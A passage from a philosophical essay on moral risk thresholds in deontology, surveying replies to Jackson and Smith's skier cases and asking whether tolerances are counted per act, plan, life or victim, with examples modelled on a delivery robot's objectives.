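His more serious objection concerns Joe, a soldier fighting a just war. Joe can end the war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which is certain to kill a million civilians.

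Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk of death per person. Shooting the brother exceeds it, but destroying one of the ten cities at random does not, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of being killed. If Joe had to choose between the two, he would have to destroy a city and kill a million civilians to avoid a roughly one-in-ten chance of killing one person.

A defender could add a second limit, on the number of innocent people an act may be expected to kill. Destroying a city would violate it. But if this limit is also absolute and applies to single acts, acts that each stay within it can together exceed it, so the original problem returns. If it applies to the whole series, whether one shot is permissible depends on the others, which the appeal to individual objections was supposed to avoid.

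### Counting earlier acts

Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, replies to Jackson and Smith differently. As Huemer understands the view, the threshold applies to sequences as well as to single acts. The rescuer may shoot the second skier only if he hasn't shot the first, because the two shots together would take the total risk above 5%. Huemer's principle doesn't apply, since each shot is permissible only if the rescuer doesn't fire the other. The threshold is therefore a pathwise budget, and the first shot uses four-fifths of it.

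This is fairly believable for two skiers. The ten people below the second avalanche die because the rescuer has already saved somebody else, but absolutists accept that obeying a prohibition can result in deaths.

Criminal trials are harder to accommodate. Many absolutists hold that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the risk threshold is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. Huemer calls such a policy more than sufficiently cautious. But if each conviction carried a risk of almost one in 20,000, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after little more than a thousand convictions. In a country with millions of trials, the courts would have to stop punishing people almost at once, unless the standard of proof or the threshold were absurdly high.

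The total also depends on whose acts are included. If every jury's verdicts count towards the same total, each conviction raises the standard of proof for later trials, even in courts where nobody has heard of the earlier cases. If people answer only for their own verdicts, two members of the same jury may need different standards. With a threshold of 5%, a new juror could convict at 95% certainty of guilt, but a juror who once helped convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%.

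The defender might count acts together only if they belong to the same emergency or plan, so that courts could still treat each trial separately. But the defender would then have to explain why we should group two skiers on one afternoon but not two trials in one courtroom.

### Accepting that the pair is wrong

Another possible reply is to reject agglomeration, even with Huemer's condition, and say that each shot is permissible but the pair is not. Tenenbaum and Raffman similarly hold that a series of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is, as with the self-torturer.

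But the self-torturer ends up in a state that nobody would choose for the money. The 17 shots, by contrast, save 170 people and kill 0.68 innocent people on average, the same ratio as for one shot. An absolutist won't weigh deaths against lives saved, but still has to explain what gets worse as the shots add up. If the answer is only that the total has passed 5%, it is circular, because it assumes the threshold it is supposed to justify.

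Rejecting agglomeration also doesn't help with the single bullet. The threshold forbids the rescuer's one act there but permits two acts with the same victims and the same chances. Lee-Stronach proves that this kind of mismatch is general. It applies to any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that permits some risky acts but forbids others that aren't certain to violate the prohibition. Such a rule must draw a line, whether in the probability of a violation, the average number of violations or some other statistic. In a world with enough different risks, acts on the permitted side will add up to a set of possible outcomes on the forbidden side. The rule then judges the same conduct differently depending on whether someone describes it as several acts or one.

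Lee-Stronach mentions that one could resist this conclusion by holding that a series of acts has moral properties that its members lack, or that there is one correct level at which to describe what people do. He thinks it is difficult to say what that level is without choosing it merely to escape the problem.

### Is the pair an act at all?

Tarsney chooses the level of the single choice. On his view, which he calls *Minimalism*, moral theories of this kind assess only the options within one choice. The threshold doesn't apply to a pair of options from two different choices, because the pair has no risk of its own. Any moral status the pair has comes from the status of its members and the rules of logic. Each shot is right, so shooting both is right, and agglomeration holds. The error in step 4 was to treat the pair as another option.

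He supports this with the familiar deontological rule that a person may not lie now, even to prevent themselves from telling five equally serious lies later. The rule applies to the present choice and doesn't let the agent trade one violation against others. That would explain why deontologists have no way to score a series of choices.

Tarsney says that the rescuer with one bullet still makes two choices, whether to kill the first skier and whether to kill the second, though a single movement carries out both. He compares the case to a machine with four buttons. One sends a white lie to a friend, one steals $1,000 from a large company for charity, one does both and one does neither. Whoever presses a button decides two moral questions with one movement. Tarsney suggests counting choices by how many things the agent can control independently.

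This has the odd consequence, which he acknowledges, that whether a shot is permissible can depend on options the rescuer doesn't use. Suppose the rescuer can shoot both skiers with one bullet or hold fire, but can't shoot just one of them. This single choice carries a risk of 7.84%, so the rescuer must let 20 people die. If the rescuer could also have shot each skier separately, the same bullet with the same consequences would have been permissible.

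Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives another reason to doubt that the 7.84% matters morally. In his view, deontological rules apply primarily to intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person performs. He objects to the usual picture, in which the same act is more or less likely to happen and the theory multiplies that probability by some value. In one of his examples, a driver could take a truck of food to famine victims across farmland where children often play and can't be seen from the cab. Crossing is wrong then, but during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver seems required to cross. Tenenbaum grants that likelihood matters in such cases, but denies that deontologists have to put a number on it and multiply.

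On this approach, one would ask what the rescuer intentionally does, and a sum of probabilities is not an act. This reasoning works for shots fired years apart by someone who never expected a second emergency. It works less well for the two skiers, because a rescuer who sees both and decides to shoot both intends the two shootings together.

### A thousand buttons

Tarsney starts with a case in which someone is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, then changes the case a little at a time. He argues that absolutists will have to draw an awkward line somewhere, whichever reply they choose.

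1. A thousand people each run such a risk, independently, to save different groups of ten.
2. One person runs all thousand risks over a lifetime.
3. She runs them all at the same moment. (Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers, each on its own button.)
4. She presses a master button that does the same as all the others.
5. The master button is the only one, so she makes a single choice.
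6. The risks are linked so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent.
7. She knows the names of those ten.

If none of the changes makes a permissible act wrong, she is permitted to knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false. It is hard to argue that any of the changes makes the act wrong, because the outcome hardly varies. Even in the first case, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%.

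Each reply to Jackson and Smith has to reject one of these changes. Someone who counts all of a person's earlier acts has to object when one person takes over the thousand risks. Tarsney finds it implausible that she may not take a risk that others may take merely because she has used up her own allowance. He would object when the separate buttons disappear, which he considers the least bad option. Someone who counts each potential victim's risk separately can accept that change too, since each target still has only a 1% chance of being killed while innocent, even when exactly ten of them are innocent. But that person has to object when the agent learns who the ten are. On this view, she may kill ten innocent people as long as she avoids finding out who they are.

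### Replacing the threshold

Jackson and Smith (2016) return to the subject in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. According to Tarsney, they further object that any particular threshold looks arbitrary, because it is hard to see why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28% chance absolutely forbidden.

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts. He imagines that he has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. From best to worst, the outcomes are keeping a promise, enjoying the game when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. Let p be the chance that he promised. Painting gives an outcome at least as good as enjoying the game with probability p, and going to the game does so with probability 1 − p. Once p reaches 50%, painting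 is at least as likely as the game to give a result as good as any outcome on the list, and for some outcomes it is more likely. Painting then *stochastically dominates* the game, and choosing the game would be irrational.

This gives a threshold of 50% in the simplest cases. Tarsney agrees that this is far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and offers it as a minimum to which deontologists may add stricter rules. The threshold is a better response to the charge of arbitrariness than to the problem of the skiers, since 17 shots with a 4% risk each have a combined risk above 50%.

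Huemer would give up absolute prohibitions instead. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, a violation with probability p can count with weight pW. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as heavily as losing 200 lives. A 4% chance of killing one then counts as eight lives, less than the ten that each shot saves. Two shots count as 16 lives against 20 saved, and 17 shots as 136 against 170. If the weight were 300, any number of shots would be wrong, even one. Grouping the shots differently never changes the verdict. Moderate deontologists can accept this, but an absolutist can't, because with a weight of 200 it would be permissible to kill an innocent person for certain to save 201 others.

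The more recent *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) sets out five conditions for a model in which benefits can justify small risks of a violation but never large ones. It explains that such a model is difficult to find because, if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk.

Lee-Stronach proposes to avoid this by putting an upper limit on the value of doing good when it conflicts with doing right. Additional benefits then count for less and less, and never add up to enough to justify a violation that is certain to occur. He argues that this fits a long tradition in which the value of a good deed depends on not wronging someone to do it. He recognises that the limit needs a justification, since it is unclear why helping one person should matter less because others have been helped. He also defends a strict ranking, on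 which any chance of doing wrong outweighs any certainty of doing good.

With the limit, it also matters again whether we judge each act alone or the series as a whole. Suppose killing an innocent person does 100 units of harm and saving n people does 90n/(n + 90) units of good. The good is always below 90, so a certain killing is never justified. One shot saves ten people, which does 9 units of good, with an average harm of 4. But 17 shots together do about 59 units of good, with an average harm of 68. A rescuer who judges each shot alone will fire all 17, while one who counts everyone saved so far will stop after five, because saving the sixth group adds less than 4 units of good.

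## Should a moral tolerance be counted per act, per plan, per life or per victim?

A threshold for moral risk gives very little guidance until somebody decides what it applies to. The rescuer with the rifle may shoot every skier if each shot counts separately, but must stop after the first if the shots count together. In a more ordinary example from Tenenbaum, someone takes a dog to work at a large company, knowing that one colleague is allergic to dogs but not which one. The colleague would react only after a long time in a small space with the dog, which could happen only if they got stuck in a lift together. The chance is tiny, so bringing the dog seems acceptable. Then the owner becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but together the rides create a significant risk.

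Suppose each ride carries a one-in-a-million risk of a serious reaction, and the operator makes 200 rides a day on 250 days a year. The risk over a year is then about 5%. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the rides the operator may take depend on what the tolerance covers:

| The tolerance covers | One allergic colleague | A different allergic visitor each day |
|---|---|---|
| each act | every ride | every ride |
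| each plan (a year in the job with the dog) | none | none |
| each life | the first 1,000 rides | the first 1,000 rides |
| each victim | the first 1,000 rides | every ride |

The operator makes 1,000 rides in five days, so the answers range from no rides at all to a whole career of them.

### Each act on its own

The case for counting each act separately is that a person's past doesn't seem to change what they owe others now. A colleague who steps into the lift today faces the same risk whether this is the operator's first ride or the ten-thousandth. Tarsney's Minimalism, on which moral theories assess only the options within a single choice, supports this view. A per-act tolerance is also easy to follow, because nobody has to keep track of their past acts.

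But repeated acts can each stay within the limit while their combined risk exceeds it, as Tenenbaum shows with a case about guns. It is obviously wrong to shoot at Mary with a six-shot revolver that has four bullets in it, which carries a 66.7% risk of firing. It would be no better to shoot at her with six revolvers that have one bullet each, since the chance that at least one fires is 66.5%. The same is true of shooting at her with 220 guns that each have 200 chambers and one bullet. Each shot then carries a risk of just 0.5%, but the overall risk is still about 67%.

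Shooting at Mary for no good reason is wrong however small the risk, but that doesn't help defend a per-act tolerance of 1% if each shot achieves something that would justify a 0.5% risk by itself. All 220 shots would then be permissible, and together they would probably kill Mary.

### Plans and policies

Tenenbaum's own view starts from what a person knows rather than from probabilities. Suppose a soldier may kill a culpable attacker in self-defence but may not kill anyone else. He may shoot if and only if he knows that his target is a culpable attacker. Because this rule contains no probability, there is nothing to add up from one shot to the next.

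But a similar problem comes back. The soldier may know each time that his target is culpable, and also know that in a long war he is likely to make a mistake eventually. The rule seems to forbid him to fight if he thinks about the whole war in advance, because he doesn't know that he will kill only culpable people, yet he does nothing wrong if he thinks about one shot at a time. Tenenbaum says it would be absurd for the permission to depend on which of these he happens to think about.

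Tenenbaum's solution is that committing to a series of acts, or adopting a policy, is itself a further act with its own moral status. People who know they will carry out the whole series can't choose to consider only its parts. The lift operator may bring the dog on any particular ride, but not every day. Tenenbaum supports this by asking what the owner could say after an accident. Someone who rarely brought the dog could apologise and call it a tragic coincidence. An operator who brought it every day would have no such excuse, because an accident was likely sooner or later. A policy of leaving the dog at home still allows a few exceptions, since an operator who broke it very rarely could still offer that excuse.

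People reason like this about their own safety too. A careful cyclist might ride to a concert once, then get a job at the same venue and decide against cycling there every day for ten years because of the total risk. If the risks are independent and the value of each ride stays the same, standard expected utility theory rules out making both choices, but Tenenbaum sees nothing clearly irrational in doing so.

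He doesn't treat all series alike. Firing many guns at Mary is essentially the same act as firing one gun with the same total risk. But setting up criminal courts is a different act from conducting a trial, and declaring war is a different act from fighting a battle, because the acts in each pair have different ends. He can therefore accept a system of criminal punishment that will almost certainly punish some innocent people over time. He would still reject a system that deliberately punished Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, even if this reduced the number of wrongful punishments.

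It is hard to say where a plan begins and ends. Suppose the company hires the lift operator by the day, and he decides each morning whether to bring the dog, without ever adopting a policy. Tenenbaum could reply that after a few weeks the operator knows what he is doing. But then the limit depends on what people foresee rather than what they intend, and most people can foresee that they will take small risks for the rest of their lives. A plan would therefore cover a whole life if foresight is enough, while people could avoid the limit by never planning ahead if it isn't.

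Merging acts into a plan can also loosen a rule. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses legal philosopher Michael Moore's threshold view, on which torturing an innocent person is permissible or even mandatory only if it saves enough people. Suppose "enough" means 1,000, and two bombs threaten 500 people each. Torturing an innocent person would reveal the location of one bomb, and torturing the same person again would reveal the other. If each act counts separately, both are wrong. If they count as one plan, the plan saves 1,000 people and is permissible. Merging acts therefore makes it harder to stay under a limit on risk but easier to reach a threshold for benefits, so an agent who can choose how to group acts can pick the grouping that permits what it wants to do.

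According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary additions to deontology. The choice of unit makes this worse, because even an agreed figure of 1,000 lives doesn't settle whether the torture is permissible. Cook argues that people can locate thresholds without arbitrariness by a democratic appeal to common moral intuitions. That might work for the number, but the wording of the question already fixes the unit, and people would probably give different answers about one ride with the dog and about a year of them.

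### A whole life

Counting over a whole life removes the need to say where one plan stops and the next begins. It also caps the total tolerated loss, however the agent divides it up. Hawley's reply to Jackson and Smith, as Huemer reads it, partly takes this approach, because the rescuer's first shot counts against the second.

But a lifetime limit seems to let people endanger others because they have been careful in the past. Suppose nobody may run more than a 1% risk, over a lifetime, of killing someone on the road. One woman has driven for decades and has used 0.9 percentage points of this allowance. Her neighbour has always taken the bus and has used none. Both are late for a train, and speeding through a village to catch it would carry a 0.5% risk of killing someone. The rule forbids the driver to speed but permits the neighbour to. The villagers would be in equal danger from either woman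 and gained nothing from the neighbour's years on the bus, so it is hard to see why those years should make it permissible for her to endanger them.

We could add a separate limit on each act, so that nobody can use up a lifetime's allowance on one large risk, but people in the same situation would still have different permissions. If an ordinary trip carries a risk of one in five million, someone who makes two trips a day reaches the 1% lifetime limit after about 68 years. An ambulance driver who makes 20 trips a day reaches it in about seven. The ambulance driver would then have to stop, even though each trip is at least as worthwhile as other people's drives to the shops.

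The lift operator's total looks objectionable because he could easily leave the dog at home, while the ambulance driver's looks acceptable because every trip has a good reason. A lifetime limit on risk doesn't distinguish these cases. A limit on slack could to some extent, because it counts only the loss the agent could have avoided. If the safest alternative is to leave a patient to die, driving the ambulance may involve no concession at all. But this requires counting the patient's death and the pedestrian's death in the same total, which many deontologists would object to.

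### Each potential victim

The villagers' complaint suggests counting the risk to each person instead of the risk from each agent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch take this view of the two skiers. Lazar gives a reason for it in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, which is that a claim belongs to one person and rests on that person's interests alone. This is why she can waive it without asking anyone else. The allergic colleague could accept the risk for herself because she likes the dog, but not for the next passenger.

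If the same colleague is at risk on every ride, this view forbids the operator from continuing after five days. It has a better reason than a lifetime limit does, because all 50,000 rides a year endanger her. But suppose the building has ten lifts, and each operator has a dog. She may then face ten times the tolerance even though no operator has exceeded it. If we limit her total exposure instead, what each operator may do depends on what the other nine have already done, so two people in the same situation can again have different permissions.

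The other problem arises when a great many people each bear a tiny risk. Tenenbaum grants that he may drive his personal trainer to a shop for running shoes even though there is a one-in-seven-billion chance that the drive will kill the trainer. Now suppose his car contains a virus that will escape if he drives. At any moment, exactly one person in the world isn't immune to it. The virus will move very fast from host to host until it reaches someone who isn't immune and kills them. Each person, like the trainer, faces a risk of about one in seven billion, but somebody will almost certainly die. Tenenbaum says that driving is surely wrong in this case, and that the eventual victim will be a particular person with a complaint that the driver must have anticipated.

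Contractualists have tried hard to work out when such a complaint counts. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is permissible only if it is justifiable to each person affected, and in general the strongest individual complaint decides. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines this view with three cases by Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government has two ways to contain it. One would certainly cost Bob Johnson of Florida a leg. The other would give each of 40 million Californians a one-in-40-million risk of death. The cases differ in how that risk comes about:

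- In *Dust*, exactly one Californian has a genetic predisposition that makes the side effect fatal, but nobody knows who it is.
- In *Wheel*, a giant roulette wheel picks one Californian by pure chance.
- In *Guns*, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each fires at random with a chance of one in 40 million. The chance that at least one person dies is 63%, and the chance that at least two die is 26%.

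If we discount each named person's complaint by the risk to that person, no Californian has a strong complaint, and the government should spare Bob's leg in every case. In *Dust* this means knowingly letting someone die to save a leg. Steuwer avoids that result by pointing out that the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die, whoever they are, so their complaint is against certain death. In *Wheel*, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has picked someone, so Steuwer permits the government to endanger the Californians. Otsuka thinks the government should spare the Californians in both cases.

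Steuwer's view would make the virus case depend on physics. If the path of the virus is already fixed, driving is certain to kill a particular person. If the path is truly random, each person faces only a one-in-seven-billion chance of being killed, and the trip to the shop seems permissible. This is strange, because the driver knows the same facts and one person dies either way.

Trying to fix this by adding up all the small complaints causes trouble in other cases. In an example of Scanlon's that Steuwer retells, a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Almost everyone thinks we should rescue him, but if we add up the annoyance of millions of viewers, it will eventually outweigh his pain.

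Many philosophers therefore accept *partial aggregation*, also called limited aggregation. On this view, lesser harms can together outweigh a more serious harm only if each is serious enough in comparison. In Lazar's examples, enough people's legs might outweigh one person's life, but no number of headaches could. He suggests testing whether a harm is serious enough by asking whether someone would have to bear it to save a stranger's life. A person would have to put up with a headache, but wouldn't have to sacrifice both legs.

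Repeated risks make this view harder to defend. It seems fine to drive to a pharmacy for someone's headache tablets, even with a one-in-ten-million risk of killing a pedestrian. Over ten million such trips, we should expect one death and ten million relieved headaches, an exchange that partial aggregation forbids when the death is certain. Lazar asks whether anyone who tolerates small risks has given up absolutism over the long run, and tries to find a principle that avoids this.

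Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that partial aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts in cases with risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk isn't the source of the problem, because exactly parallel arguments apply when every outcome is certain. Wu argues that partial aggregation conflicts with principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and that we should reject those principles. If Wu is right, a series of acceptable choices can add up to an exchange that would be unacceptable as a single choice. This is close to what Tenenbaum says about the lift operator, so even if we count tolerance per victim, we still have to ask how acts combine.

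Other defenders of these views focus on the risk itself. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular versions of both the view based on each person's prospects and the view based on how things turn out. Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use orthodox expected utility theory to defend the absolute priority of a life over headaches. Applying that theory requires deciding how much each possible outcome includes. If an outcome is the result of one trip, repetition can produce the unwanted exchange. If it includes every trip a person ever makes, the tolerance is again counted per life.

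Judging by each person's prospects can also make an agent drop a plan halfway. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* imagines people hidden in suitcases. Pushing the top suitcase for an hour will save two people but harm the person inside it. As long as nobody knows who is in which suitcase, pushing improves everyone's chances. But if the agent finds out before the hour is over, pushing is no longer good for the person in the top suitcase, so the agent stops, having mildly traumatised that person and helped nobody. The delivery robot similarly changed its plan when it learned whether its job was at A or B.

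### How well does slack model a duty?

Slack can represent three of the four ways of counting fairly directly. Per-step slack counts each act, and a pathwise budget can cover a plan or a whole life, depending on when it starts and ends. Slack also fits the common thought that tiny differences in risk shouldn't always decide what we do. Tenenbaum describes someone in a boat who sees three people drowning in each of two bays and can reach only one bay in time. The chance of success is 98% in the right bay and 97% in the left. He thinks a deontologist should be able to let the rescuer toss a coin, so that each group has a fair chance. An agent with lives as its priority, fairness as its secondary objective and a little slack would toss the coin.

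A fixed slack fits less well when the numbers change. With three people in each bay, going left loses 0.03 lives on average, and a fair coin toss loses half that, 0.015. With 20 in each bay, the toss loses 0.1, so a slack of 0.05 lives would permit it in the first case and forbid it in the second. Tenenbaum thinks the permission shouldn't depend on the numbers. A proportional slack of 0.6% would avoid this dependence, but it would also let the agent toss a coin between saving 10,100 people for certain and saving 10,200.

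A per-victim tolerance is harder to represent, because slack normally applies to everyone's losses added together. If the delivery robot takes 100 shortcuts past the same house, each with a 0.001 risk of a collision, the family there faces all 0.1 expected collisions. If it takes one shortcut past each of 100 houses, each family faces only 0.001. The priority value is the same in both cases, so a budget of 0.1 permits both.

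A designer could give each person a separate limit, but then even the policy with the lowest total risk might not meet every limit. Suppose the robot has to pass either Ann's house or Ben's, and passing a house adds 0.001 to the risk of the person who lives there. Each of them would be safest if the robot always passed the other's house. The best it can do for both is to alternate, which adds an average of 0.0005 per trip to each person's risk compared with their own safest option. If each of them has a slack of 0.0004, no policy is permitted. Pooled slack always permits some policy, and here it permits both routes because their total risk is the same, but it doesn't protect each person separately.

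Deontologists also usually hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A count of expected injuries ignores this difference, giving the same score to a robot that leaves a box where someone will trip over it and a robot that fails to move a box left by someone else. The designer could count only injuries that the robot causes, but the robot could still trade one injury against another. Suppose knocking a pedestrian down today would prevent the robot from hitting two people next week. Ignoring discounting, knocking the pedestrian down is then the safest policy, so the robot would do it even with no slack. Someone who believes in a duty not to harm people would say that the robot must not do it. On Tenenbaum's account, this is because the duty forbids a kind of act, whereas the priority value measures how few such acts occur.

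The kind of act can matter even if the risk is the same. Tenenbaum says that he drives rather badly and shoots extremely badly, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fired a few shots at from ten metres away. Only the shooting counts as endangering someone, even if he would do either just to amuse his baby. A slack test that measured only the chance of death would rate the shooting as more acceptable. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, asks whether mathematical functions are the right way to think about limits on deontology, given the sudden jumps in our moral judgments.

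An expected budget also doesn't reflect how deaths are distributed across the possible outcomes. In an example by Victor Tadros that Steuwer discusses, one option is certain to kill exactly one person, while the other has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing two. Both kill one person on average, so they use the same amount of the budget. Tadros thinks the difference between them should matter.

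Finally, someone who takes a permissible risk may still have to make amends. Tenenbaum says that the office worker who rarely brought the dog would still owe the colleague an apology or compensation if she had a reaction. On Lazar's view, failing to protect an interest that someone has a claim to can wrong that person even when the act was permissible overall. Slack doesn't account for this. If each shortcut uses 0.001 of the robot's budget, the robot has the same budget left whether or not it hits someone. The designer could add a duty of repair as another objective, ranked above speed. The robot would then have to record whom it had hit and what it had done for them since, because a running total of expected collisions doesn't include that information.
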